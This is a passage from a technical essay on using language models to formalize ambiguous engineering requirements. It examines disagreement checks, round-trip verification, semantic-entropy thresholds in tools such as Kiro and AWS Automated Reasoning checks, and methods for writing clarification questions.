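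Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much different models help when two of them judge whether claims are true. They use a formula for how often both make the same mistake, and it can be adapted to missed readings. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of ambiguous requirements for which each model never writes a certain reading, and let ρ be the correlation between these omissions. The share for which neither model writes it is

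`m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))`

Suppose each model omits the reading in 30% of cases. Depending on the correlation, two models would both omit it in the following share of cases:

| Second model | ρ | Both omit the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Completely independent | 0 | 9.0% |
| From a different family | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| From the same family | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| Identical in its habits | 1 | 30.0% |

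The middle two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for errors in judging claims. They used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The 30% is an assumption. With these numbers, adding a second model nearly halves the misses, but choosing it from a different family instead of the same one gains only about two percentage points.

Their own data showed no clearer advantage for pairing models from different families. With one method, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the pairs from different families did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as whether the models' errors overlapped. Adding many more models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding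 that nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much independent information as two votes.

All these results concern questions with a right answer, and models may share readings more or less often than they share mistakes. Saha and colleagues tested robot instructions, which are closer to requirements, and even two models from different companies missed more than a third of the ambiguous ones.

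Different models also make different mistakes, which adds false alarms, as Yang and colleagues found when they compared programs. Splitting a fixed number of samples among two or three models is still better than taking them all from one, provided that someone looks for the cause of each disagreement. A reading that no model produces has to come from another source, such as a grammar-based parser or a colleague who reads the sentence differently.

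### The round-trip check

Another way to check a formula without a known correct answer is to translate it back into words. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a procedure with four steps:

1. A model formalizes the requirement.
2. In a separate call, a model translates the formula back into ordinary language without seeing the requirement.
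3. In another call, a model formalizes this description.
4. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

If the two formulas aren't equivalent, a model tries to identify the faulty translation and repairs it, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. The table gives the percentage of rules whose two formulas were equivalent.

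| Rules | Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 66.2 | 77.9 |

For some rules, every repair method failed. Some of these rules contained an idea that the schema had no variable for, so the two formalizations used different substitutes. Others had nested conditions, exceptions, or thresholds that depended on another quantity. A disagreement check would probably flag many of these rules, even if a lawyer found them clear.

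Using a model to diagnose the failures worked well only with the right model or prompt. GPT-5.2 attributed the failure to the first translation in 83% of its attempts on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. Its prompt included an instruction to examine the translations in order and stop at the first fault. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction and repeated the diagnosis, the shares fell to 9% and 16%. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the final pass rates rose to 90.7% and 94.7%. Similarly, when a model is asked why several formulas disagree, its answer may depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible causes.

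Passing the round trip is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the solver compares the first formula with a second one that a model derived from it, not with the original requirement. If the first formula is wrong, an accurate description of it, accurately formalized, will reproduce the error. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a condition lost in the first translation can be missing from both formulas, in which case the solver won't detect the omission.

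They therefore had a small language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. It judged that the back-translation was unrelated to the original or contradicted it for 16% of the rules that passed and 28% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that a translation is faithful, probably because a rule that is hard to translate tends to cause trouble at every step. The language model makes mistakes on legal text, so the true share of passing rules with wrong translations could be higher or lower than 16%.

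An ambiguous requirement can pass even if every translation is accurate. Suppose a model formalizes the brake requirement as `G(press → ¬auto)`. An accurate back-translation would be "whenever the pilot engages the brake, the autopilot must be off at that same step". Unlike the original requirement, this sentence has only one reading, so the next translation gives the same formula and the requirement passes. It would also have passed if the model had started with the formula that keeps the autopilot off until the pilot releases the brake.

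Better translators make misleading agreement more likely. If a model produces two readings equally often, five separate samples will usually reveal both, but a round trip with perfect translations never will. The repairs don't help, because they are designed only to make the two formulas equivalent, which can happen without anyone considering another reading.

VERIMED's results may include examples of this. Hall and Eiers also ran a round-trip check, and all 64 hemodialysis requirements passed, although the disagreement check had flagged 12 of them. These results conflict only if the 12 went into the round trip in their original wording, and Hall and Eiers don't say outright whether they did. In their description of the system, only requirements that have passed the ambiguity check go on to the main translation, so the 12 would already have been rewritten. But their description of the experiment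 refers to the full requirement set, and a results table gives one of the 12, about bypass mode and dialysate conductivity, in its original wording.

Hall and Eiers therefore seem more likely to have used the original text. If so, 12 requirements that produced several different formulas all passed the round trip. If they used the rewritten text instead, the perfect score doesn't show how the round trip handles ambiguous wording. Either way, the score isn't a reason to think that the original 64 requirements were clear.

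The round trip was more informative on a second set of requirements, for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. Of 144 requirements, 135 passed at first and the other nine passed after one repair. The mismatches included mixed-up alarm values and missing "otherwise" branches. These are translation errors that clearer wording in the requirements could not have prevented.

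## Deciding whether to accept, ask or refuse

After a disagreement check sorts the formulas into groups, a program needs a rule for acting on the result. VERIMED uses the simplest rule and flags a requirement whenever there is more than one group. This treats one stray formula among five the same as an even split, and it doesn't distinguish a requirement with two readings from one that the model can't translate at all. Two Amazon products use more graduated rules. Kiro scores how widely the formulas are spread, and Automated Reasoning checks, the service that compares chatbot answers with a written policy, counts how many models agree.

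### Semantic entropy

Kiro's score is semantic entropy, which measures how evenly a set of answers is spread over different meanings. If pᵢ is the share of the formulas in group i, then

`H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ`

The result is in bits. A single group gives 0, and two equal groups give 1, the uncertainty of a coin toss. For three formulas against two, H is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or 0.97. Five formulas can divide in only seven ways:

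| Sizes of the groups | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 |

With five samples, thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 have the same effect because no possible score lies between them. The maximum score, log₂ N, grows with the number of samples N and reaches 3.32 bits for ten different formulas. A threshold that works for five samples may therefore not suit ten.

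*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the measure for ordinary text. The measure adds up the probabilities that a model gives to all answers with the same meaning. Counting formulas is a cruder estimate, but it also works when a model's probabilities are unavailable. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used the measure to detect answers that are both arbitrary and wrong.

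When the answers are formulas, a solver can decide exactly which ones mean the same thing, which is much harder to do with ordinary sentences. But the measure was meant to detect gaps in a model's knowledge, and the calculation is the same whether the answers vary because of those gaps or because of unclear wording.

### Kiro's two thresholds

In its account of requirements analysis, published in May 2026, Kiro describes two adjustable thresholds that lead to three outcomes:

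- **Low entropy:** Kiro takes the model to be confident and accepts a formula from the largest group.
- **Middling entropy:** Kiro takes the model to have found a few main readings and asks the user about the difference between the top two.
- **High entropy:** Kiro takes the model to be "most likely hallucinating", abandons the translation and calls for the requirement to be reworded.

The lower threshold determines whether one differing formula is enough to flag a requirement. The table shows how often, in per cent, a check with five samples would flag a requirement if it flagged every disagreement, and if it accepted requirements for which four of the five formulas agree.

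| | Flag any disagreement | Accept four against one |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings, the rarer one appearing 50% of the time | 94 | 63 |
| Two readings, the rarer one appearing 20% of the time | 67 | 26 |
| Two readings, the rarer one appearing 10% of the time | 41 | 8 |
| One reading, mistranslated 2% of the time | 10 | 0.4 |

Accepting a four-to-one majority removes nearly all the false alarms caused by occasional mistakes. It also makes the program much less likely to find a less common reading, so it's a poor choice for safety requirements unless the program takes many more samples.

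Entropy also discards useful information. Suppose ten samples split seven to three for one requirement and eight, one and one for another. The first split looks like two readings, while the second looks like one reading with two errors. The first scores 0.88 bits and the second 0.92, so any lower threshold high enough to accept the second requirement would also accept the first. The size of the second-largest group would distinguish them, since it is three for the first and one for the second.

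The upper threshold has a different problem, because separate ambiguities add up. For example, the hemodialysis requirement about a flow of 0 to 200 mL/min left both endpoints unclear and produced four distinct formulas. If the model splits evenly and independently on both endpoints, the entropy is 2 bits. In a set of five samples, four distinct formulas give a score of 1.92, close to the maximum. A program with an upper threshold of 1.5 would refuse this requirement, although two short questions would resolve it. Rewording the requirement would also work, but its author would have to find the ambiguities without a witness that shows them.

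Before the entropy calculation, a model rewrites requirements that are too general or contradict one another, and this can affect the score. In Kiro's rental example, one criterion is to "remove the Property record" and another is to retain records for audit. The rewrite changes the first so that the platform marks the record as deleted and hides it from users. That is a sensible inference from the second criterion, but if the formalizations start from the rewritten sentence, they can't show that the original had two readings.

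Second, a model proposes background facts several times, and Kiro keeps those that come up often enough, which amounts to a third threshold. If it is too strict, Kiro drops facts it needs, and formulas that differ only in impossible situations raise the entropy. If it is too lenient, a false fact may get through and merge groups that should be separate. Kiro names this kind of implicit knowledge as the area with the most room for improvement.

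Kiro reports that language models "appear quite good at" formalizing individual criteria, but it doesn't publish accuracy figures, the number of samples or the threshold values. Sharma's product announcement, *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, and Kiro's user documentation, *Analyze Requirements* (updated November 17, 2026), don't give accuracy figures for the analysis either. According to the documentation, users can dismiss a question if the ambiguity is intentional. Amazon could roughly estimate the false-alarm rate from how often users do this, but dismissals wouldn't reveal the ambiguities that the analysis missed.

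### When the score is low but the wording is unclear

A model that interprets a sentence the same way every time produces low entropy, even if the sentence is unclear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how common this is with 539 factual questions, each in three versions. One version had a single correct answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one had too little context to make any interpretation clearly more likely than another. Human annotators checked every question.

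Five models answered a mix of clear and ambiguous questions, and the researchers calculated 16 uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy. If a model answered an ambiguous question instead of asking for clarification, they counted the answer as wrong. They then measured how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy reached 0.589 on the clear questions but only 0.444 when the set also included the ambiguous ones. No score did better than 0.453 on the mixed set.

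The ambiguous questions tended to *lower* the uncertainty scores, but a disagreement check needs ambiguity to raise them. The models were GPT-4.1 and four open ones, all old by now, and a factual question with a missing name is not much like an engineering requirement. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat low entropy as a sign of clear wording. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the related criticism that semantic entropy makes a wrong answer look reliable if every sample repeats it.

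Questions with several acceptable answers were also a problem, because they raised the scores. A model asked to name a desert animal may give a different one each time without being unsure. This should matter less for formulas, since one formula can allow many behaviours.

It may help to measure ambiguity separately from uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about ambiguity to an uncertainty score improved predictions of a model's errors for every model, dataset and score in the study. However, some of the predictors needed training examples labeled for ambiguity, which few engineering teams have for their requirements.

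A threshold may not transfer from one subject to another either. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) examined formulas that five models wrote for SMT solvers and found that the most useful warning signs depended on the task. A combination of signs reduced errors by 14% to 100% while rejecting few outputs. The study covered errors rather than ambiguities, but the same caution applies. A company using such a system would do well to label some of its own requirements and use them to set the thresholds.

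### Amazon's confidence threshold

In Automated Reasoning checks, three models each translate the chatbot's exchange into a premise P and a conclusion C, which a solver can check against logical rules drawn from the policy. A translation's confidence is the share of the three translations that support it. An and colleagues count a translation as supporting "if P then C" if it logically implies that statement without making P contradictory.

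The company sets the minimum confidence. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a translation that meets this threshold goes to the solver for a verdict. If any translation falls below it, the service reports an ambiguity, with up to two competing translations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ. So if the three models produce three different translations, the user sees at most two of them, and the right one may be missing.

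With three models, the confidence of a translation can only be 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A threshold of 0.5 therefore requires two models to agree, and a threshold of 0.9 requires all three.

For example, a rule in the AWS documentation lets full-time employees with more than 12 months of service take parental leave. An employee writes, "I worked part-time for a year and have been full-time for six months. Can I take parental leave?" The chatbot answers yes. Suppose two models translate the length of service as 18 months, and the third counts only the six full-time months.

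| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (confidence 0.67) | Valid | No verdict |
| 6 months (confidence 0.33) | No verdict | No verdict |
| Report of ambiguity | Yes, beside the verdict | Yes, alone |
| If part-time work counts | Service confirms a correct answer | Correct answer goes unconfirmed |
| If part-time work doesn't count | Service confirms an unsupported answer | Unsupported answer goes unconfirmed |

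The lower threshold is better if the majority is right and worse if it is wrong. The confidence score measures only agreement, so it can't show whether the majority is right. The company has to decide whether part-time work counts. Once it adds the answer to the variable's description, all three models should translate the next such question the same way.

The report of ambiguity at the lower threshold follows from AWS's description, but it complicates the choice. The service's overall result is its most severe finding, and ambiguity ranks as the most severe kind. An application that looks only at the overall result would therefore hold the answer back at either threshold. This seems to conflict with AWS's statement that lower thresholds flag fewer inputs, so a company should test what its own application does in such a case.

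Comparing translations can also be stricter than a chatbot needs. If an employee has been away for three months in two years of service, one model might record the service as 24 months and another as 21, even though the chatbot's answer is valid either way. LINC, an earlier research system, takes a vote on the solver's verdicts instead, which would avoid this false alarm. The stricter comparison is right for a requirement, because engineers will apply the formula to many situations in which the two versions might give different results.

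Agreement among the models also applies only to the parts of the text they translated. AWS gives the example of a student who says they may submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the solver may find the statement valid. The service should list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, but someone has to read that list to catch the problem.

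### What soundness above 99% means

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues published the first version of the paper on the service in November 2025, and it already reported soundness above 99%. The revised version, with An as first author, defines soundness as 1 minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals. It tests the service on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. The researchers kept the original answers as valid examples and altered others to make them wrong, for instance by removing a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no.

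This gave 377 valid examples and 186 invalid ones. The service checked each one three times, making 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them on valid answers. The models generated the rules, with no human corrections. The last row of the table is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging the answers directly from the documents, with extended reasoning.

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness (%) | Share of approvals that were right (%) |
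|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4 | 92.2 |
| Two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| All three agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| Claude judges directly | 622 | 49 | 97.1 | 92.7 |

When all three translations had to agree, the service confirmed 14.9% of the valid answers. About one approval in 18 was wrong, a weaker result than the 99.4% soundness suggests. That error rate is compatible with high soundness because refusals do not count against soundness, and a service that approved nothing would score 100%.

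An and colleagues acknowledge this, so they report recall alongside soundness. They argue that a company with thousands of conversations a day mainly wants to know how likely any one conversation is to end in a wrong approval. An unconfirmed answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a human agent. Requirements have no such fallback, because engineers eventually need a formula for each one, and a refusal only sends the requirement back to its author.

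Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones, or nearly nine correct approvals for each wrong one. That could be worthwhile if a wrong approval would lead to a lawsuit. The difference between requiring two models to agree and requiring three is less certain, because it is only four wrong approvals in repeated runs of the same examples.

Even with only one translation, the service failed to confirm 72% of valid answers, so disagreement between translations was not the main reason they went unconfirmed. This was probably partly because nobody had corrected the rules. In a smaller test, the researchers spent several hours correcting the rules for the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The service then confirmed 20 of 44 valid statements, up from 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two out of 18 to none. The researchers had used some of these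 statements while making the corrections, so the improvement on new ones may be smaller.

Their corrections included decisions about unclear wording. The policy offers a refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether passengers who took the flight anyway can claim one. If all three models resolved this the same way, the service would report full confidence and wouldn't flag the question at any threshold.

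None of these figures measures how well the service finds ambiguity, because the examples are labeled for whether an answer is valid but not for whether its wording is unclear. If the service reports an ambiguity in a clearly worded answer, the test counts a valid answer as unconfirmed and a wrong one as a success, so false reports of ambiguity do not lower soundness.

Many of those reports may have come from faults in the schema, which a clarification question to the person using the chatbot would not have fixed. In another experiment, An and colleagues collected customer policies from six businesses and had a model revise chatbot answers using the service's feedback. Within five rounds, 83.3% of the initially invalid answers became valid, compared with 24.6% of the initially ambiguous ones. Changing the policy's rules and variables worked better for the ambiguous answers, because variables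 were missing or overlapped in meaning.

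## Writing the question and applying the answer

Suppose a disagreement check has flagged a requirement, and an engineer has ruled out a faulty schema, an impossible witness and a translation error. The requirement's author now has a real choice to make, but probably doesn't read formulas. Getting from the formulas to a corrected requirement takes six steps, shown here for the dialysate temperature that must be "within 33 to 40°C":

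1. Locate the phrase that the formulas translate differently. Here it is "within 33 to 40".
2. State the readings in ordinary language. The range includes both endpoints, neither, or only one.
3. Ask the author, for example whether the temperature may be exactly 33 °C and whether it may be exactly 40 °C.
4. Rewrite the phrase to include the answer and leave the rest of the sentence alone: "from 33 to 40 °C, including both endpoints".
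5. Formalize the new sentence several times.
6. Repeat the check. If there is still more than one group of formulas, go back to step 1.

The author sees only the question and the new sentence, so a mistake in either is likely to end up in the formula.

### Three forms of question

Kiro's question about "remove the record" offers two answers. Option A keeps the sentence as it is, meaning the record is deleted. Option B changes the sentence to say that the platform keeps the record but hides it from users. Kiro presents all its findings this way, including contradictions and gaps, so the user always chooses between keeping a sentence and accepting a specific change.

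This takes little effort, but option A has a flaw when the requirement is ambiguous. If the words "remove the record" stay in place, the next developer or model to read them can still take them the other way. Kiro also has a model rewrite the affected requirements to make the user's choices explicit, but this fixes the flaw only if the model also rewrites them when the user chooses option A.

Two options may also be too few. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, tested a system called ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements from five collections. For three of the collections, experts listed as many reasonable formalizations as they could. One requirement for a medical ventilator had 64, and one for an aircraft had 20. A few small choices can produce this many, since six independent yes-or-no choices give 64 combinations. In such cases, asking the requirement's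 author about each choice separately is easier than asking them to compare whole formulas.

A list of back-translated readings can show every group of formulas at once. For the brake requirement, the list would be:

- The autopilot must be off at the step when the pilot engages the brake.
- The autopilot must be off one step after the pilot engages the brake.
- The autopilot must be off from the step when the pilot engages the brake until the pilot releases it.

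These sentences are accurate, but a busy reader could accept the first without noticing that it lets the autopilot come back on a moment later. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found that people are poor at working out what such rules permit. They gave 62 people rules in signal temporal logic for a team of robots playing capture the flag, and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. The rules appeared as formulas, line-by-line English or decision trees. On average, people chose the correct answer from three options 45% of the time, and they did not do significantly better with the English than with the formulas.

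The participants also approved rules more often than they rejected them, even when the rules allowed their team to lose. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. Deciding whether rules guarantee a win is harder than recognizing what one sentence means, so the 45% probably doesn't apply to clarification questions. The tendency to approve is more worrying, especially if a tool shows a single back-translated reading and asks the user to confirm it.

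The third form of question describes a concrete situation, built from a witness, and asks whether the system may behave that way. ARTEMIS works like this. It shows the user a run of the system, the user accepts or rejects it, and the program discards every formula that conflicts with the answer. To choose the run, it counts how many of the remaining formulas allow each possible run *t* and how many forbid it, then looks for the run that gives the largest value of

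`min(allow(t), forbid(t))`

Any answer eliminates at least that many formulas. If every run splits the formulas about evenly, *n* formulas take about log₂ *n* answers. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, compares two formulas at a time and can need *n* − 1 answers.

For the brake requirement, the first question could be whether the autopilot may come back on at step 2 while the brake is still on. A "yes" leaves only the first formula, while a "no" leaves the second and third. Asking whether the autopilot may still be on at step 1 then decides between those two.

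ARTEMIS also keeps the situations small by splitting a requirement into parts and asking about each part separately. For example, one aviation requirement is that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup", which does not specify when the pullup starts or how long it lasts. ARTEMIS had nine candidate translations of that phrase and settled on one after three answers. The runs in the experiment averaged about three steps and three variables.

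ARTEMIS took at most 11 runs per requirement, compared with up to 93 for LTLTalk. However, a program stood in for the user and judged each run by an expert's formula, so it never gave wrong or inconsistent answers. A single wrong answer from a person eliminates the right formula, and later questions cannot restore it.

A situation is easier to judge than a general rule, but an answer about one covers only that situation. A good question can therefore describe a situation where the interpretations differ and state the rule that would follow from each answer.

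### How ClarifySTL writes its questions

ClarifySTL instead uses back-translations to help a model find the phrase to ask about, and the user never sees them. After the detector flags a requirement as ambiguous, GPT-4o translates it into a formula several times, using the same prompt at a temperature of 0.9. The model then puts each formula back into words, with fixed expressions for the symbols so that differences in style don't look like differences in meaning. It compares these descriptions with one another and with the original sentence, writes a report on where they diverge, and then writes a question based on the report. The prompt forbids questions about anything outside the report.

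Fang and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. In one, the model received only a prompt with a few examples, and in the other, it compared the formulas directly instead of their back-translations. Three graduate students in cyber-physical systems, each with at least two years' experience writing specifications in signal temporal logic, judged a question correct if it identified the unclear part of the requirement. The table shows the percentage of correct questions.

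| Model | Prompt only | Comparing formulas | Comparing back-translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 67.1 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.0 | 67.6 | 94.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6 | 66.7 | 94.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.5 | 68.6 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 60.5 | 90.7 |

Computer science students with basic training in the logic also wrote questions, and 76.6% of theirs were correct. Comparing formulas helped every model, but all of them still scored below the students. When the models compared back-translations instead, even GPT-4o-mini scored well above the students. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' limited ability to analyse symbols. Newer models are much better at formal reasoning, so the gap between the last two columns may well be smaller today.

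The three raters agreed closely (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When GPT-4o compared back-translations, they found 90.6% of its questions easy to understand and act on, up from 70.6% with the prompt alone. But all three knew the logic well, so questions clear to them may not be clear to a nurse or a pilot. The test material was also fairly easy in one respect, since every sentence contained a deliberate ambiguity.

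Fang and colleagues tried one to ten candidate formulas and found that about three were enough. The questions improved up to three, then barely changed and eventually got slightly worse. A disagreement check would need more samples, because three would usually miss a reading that appears in a tenth of the translations. ClarifySTL can use fewer because it has already classified the sentence as ambiguous by this stage and only has to locate the ambiguity. Even if all three formulas follow the same reading, the model can still detect that the descriptions are more specific than the original sentence.

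The back-translations can be wrong too. Two annotators found that 95.2% of GPT-4o's back-translations preserved the overall meaning of the formula. If the errors are independent, about one in seven sets of three contains at least one misleading back-translation. A misleading one does little harm in ClarifySTL, where a model uses the back-translations only to locate a phrase. It matters more in a tool that asks the user to choose one, because the user could approve a back-translation whose formula means something else. A round-trip check on the chosen back-translation can catch this.

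The model doesn't need several candidates to write a question about a vague requirement. The detector reports whether a time, a number or a condition is missing. GPT-4o then writes the question by reasoning step by step from worked examples with the same kind of gap. With this method, 92.6% of its questions were correct, compared with 63.8% for a plain prompt.

### When every reading is wrong

Suppose the developer of the aircraft's software sees the three readings of the brake requirement and rejects them all, adding that the autopilot must never come back on by itself. The developer has this run in mind:

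- At step 1, the pilot engages the brake and the autopilot goes off.
- At step 2, the brake is still on and the autopilot is still off.
- At step 3, the pilot releases the brake and the autopilot comes back on without anyone touching its switch.

All three formulas allow this run, so a disagreement check would never produce it as a witness. More samples wouldn't help if the schema contains only *press*, *brake* and *auto*, since no formula with these variables can distinguish a pilot who switches the autopilot on from an autopilot that comes on by itself.

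The developer's comment therefore shows that a rule is missing for when the autopilot may be re-engaged. The original sentence was incomplete as well as ambiguous about how long the autopilot stays off, and none of the three readings supplies the missing rule.

The schema needs a new variable, *reengage*, which is true at a step when the pilot operates the autopilot switch. A model could then rewrite the requirement as "When the pilot engages the manual brake, the system must disable the autopilot immediately and keep it off until the pilot re-engages it." Formalizing this sentence several times might give two formulas:

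- `G(press → (¬auto W reengage))`
- `G(press → (¬auto W (reengage ∧ ¬brake)))`

The two formulas differ if the pilot operates the switch while the brake is still on. The first lets the autopilot come on, and the second keeps it off. This is a new question that the developer may not have considered. If the developer says that the brake must be off, the sentence becomes "… and keep it off until the pilot re-engages it with the brake released". The second formula expresses that rule, and the check can run again.

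This loop depends on the developer being able to answer "none of these". A program that only asks whether a run is acceptable can choose the wrong formula even if every answer is right. The developer would reject the run in which the autopilot comes back on with the brake engaged and the run in which it is still on at step 1. These two answers eliminate the first two formulas, so the program would choose the third, which allows the autopilot to come back on by itself. Mendoza and colleagues' method always ends with one of the candidates in this way, because some candidates allow each run it shows and others forbid it, so at least one is left whatever the user answers.

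Mendoza and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write up to 1,000 candidate formulas per requirement, with instructions to avoid repeating earlier ones. For 31 of the 218 requirements (14.22%), no candidate matched a formula that the experts considered plausible. A stronger model would probably do better. In the experiment on the number of runs, the researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so the right one was always present. The 11 runs therefore measure how fast the method finds the right formula when it is among the candidates, and a real user may reach a wrong one just as quickly if it is missing.

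According to its current documentation, Kiro lets users type their own answer, dismiss a question, or repeat the analysis after editing the requirements. ClarifySTL leaves a sentence unchanged if the user replies that it isn't ambiguous. If an answer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, the tool asks the user to restate what they meant. Requirements authors also need a way to say that either behaviour is acceptable, or that they don't know yet.

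Kiro has another way to find cases where all the formulas give the same result but the author intended a different one. Its solver produces examples of what the finished requirements allow and forbid, and a model selects those that seem surprising given the feature's purpose. The user then confirms each of these or changes the requirement. The examples could well include an autopilot that comes back on when the pilot releases the brake, but the user would see it only if the model selected it.

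### Who answers

A model can also rewrite an ambiguous requirement without asking the user. VERIMED gives a model the flagged sentence, one formula from each group and the witnesses, and tells it to revise the sentence as little as possible until repeated translations agree. The user sees the result only at the end. In Hall and Eiers' experiment, this reduced the number of hemodialysis requirements with more than one formula from 12 to 0 before any user review.

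The rewritten sentences are clearer, but several of them contain decisions about how the machine should work:

| Original requirement | After rewriting | What the model decided |
|---|---|---|
| Dose the anticoagulant at the set rate or set volume | Dose it at exactly the set rate, while the patient is connected and delivery is active | Dosing by volume disappears |
| For a flow of 200 to 400 mL/min, the air limit is 0.3 mL | The limit applies above 200 mL/min | A flow of exactly 200 gets the 0.2 mL limit |
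| The temperature "parameter" must be within 33 to 40 °C | The temperature "setting" must be within 33 to 40 °C inclusive | Both endpoints are allowed, and the rule may no longer cover the measured temperature |
| After confirmation of an empty dialyzer, the blood pump cannot be started | It cannot be started or kept running | A pump that is already running must stop |
| A separate sentence limits backward delivery to 400 mL | The limit applies only under the conditions that trigger bypass and the alarm | Outside those conditions, there may be no limit |

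Some of these decisions may be what the engineers wanted. For example, applying the stricter air limit at exactly 200 mL/min is the cautious choice. Removing the option to dose by volume is much harder to defend, because the original explicitly mentions it. The new limit on backward delivery is also a concern, because the original sentence can easily be read as applying at all times.

The drop from 12 to 0 doesn't show whether the decisions were good. The loop stops when all five translations of a sentence are equivalent, and a sentence that excludes both 33 and 40 °C would meet that condition as well as one that includes them. Even if each of the 12 requirements had only two readings, there would be 4,096 possible combinations, and stating any of them clearly would bring the count to zero. Convergence shows that the model interprets the sentence consistently, but not that it interprets it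 as the author intended. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether the formulas match what the author meant.

Reviewing the sentences afterwards is weaker protection than answering a question first. The reviewer sees one precise, well-written sentence and no sign of the reading that the model rejected. If people tend to approve what they are shown, as Siu and colleagues' participants did, many will accept the sentence. Showing the original and rewritten sentences side by side would be better, with a situation where the two readings give different results.

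Kiro asks the user first, but the user can let a model choose the answer. This is reasonable when another part of the specification answers the question, as the audit criterion does in Kiro's rental example. But nothing in the hemodialysis requirements determines whether a flow of exactly 200 mL/min belongs to the lower or the upper range. A sensible rule would be to accept a model's answer only if it cites the passage that supports it, and to mark the answer as the model's so people can find it later.

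Human answers vary too. In the main experiment with ClarifySTL, ten people with at least three years' experience of the logic answered the questions, three for each defective requirement. Fang and colleagues compared the formulas that resulted from different people's answers about the same requirement, and 87.2% of the pairs matched. Some of the mismatches may have come from the translation rather than the answers. If a requirement's author is unavailable, a colleague's answer may settle the wording without matching what the author meant, so someone with the authority to decide should confirm it.

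### Checking the formula against the answer

Once the author has answered, a model has to put the answer into the sentence without changing anything else. Fang and colleagues had annotators check whether ClarifySTL's rewrites kept the original content, changed only the unclear part and added nothing that the user hadn't confirmed. With GPT-4o, 99.2% of the rewrites passed, and the lowest of the five models' figures was 97.8%. Without the instructions restricting the questions and rewrites, these figures fell only to 98.1% and 95.9%. The paper describes a sample of 50 requirements per model, but 99.2% of 50 isn't a whole number, so the percentages must be based on something else or average over several judgments. Even so, the results suggest that models can usually insert an answer without disturbing the rest of a sentence.

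The translation that follows is less reliable. In ClarifySTL's own example, the user wanted x2 to "decrease 0.5" for 30 seconds from the first time x1 exceeds 0.2, but the final formula starts the 30 seconds at time zero:

`F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5)`

This happens because `G[0,30]` isn't inside another operator that would shift its starting point. The left side of the arrow only establishes *whether* x1 exceeds 0.2, and doesn't pass on *when*. Two runs show the consequence, both with x1 first exceeding 0.2 at second 100:

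| Behaviour of x2 | Clarified requirement | Final formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for the first 30 seconds, then 0.9 for the rest of the run | Broken, because x2 doesn't decrease after second 100 | Satisfied |
| 0.9 until second 100, then a steady fall to 0.4 by second 130 | Met, because x2 decreases by 0.5 | Broken |

So the formula accepts a run the user would reject and rejects one the user would accept. Moving the second condition inside an "always" operator, as in `G[10,150](x1 > 0.2 → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5))`, would start the 30 seconds at the right moment. But it would also start a new 30-second window at every later moment when x1 is above 0.2, and the user chose only the first such moment.

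The other error, in the threshold, starts with the question. ClarifySTL asks, "What specific value should signal x2 decrease?", and the user answers 0.5, which could mean a decrease *by* 0.5 or *to* 0.5. The sentence keeps the phrase "decrease 0.5", the detector classifies it as unambiguous, and the formula uses "to 0.5". If the user meant "by 0.5", the schema is also inadequate. The basic statements of this logic compare values at a single moment, so the formula would need another variable for how far x2 has fallen since x1 exceeded 0.2.

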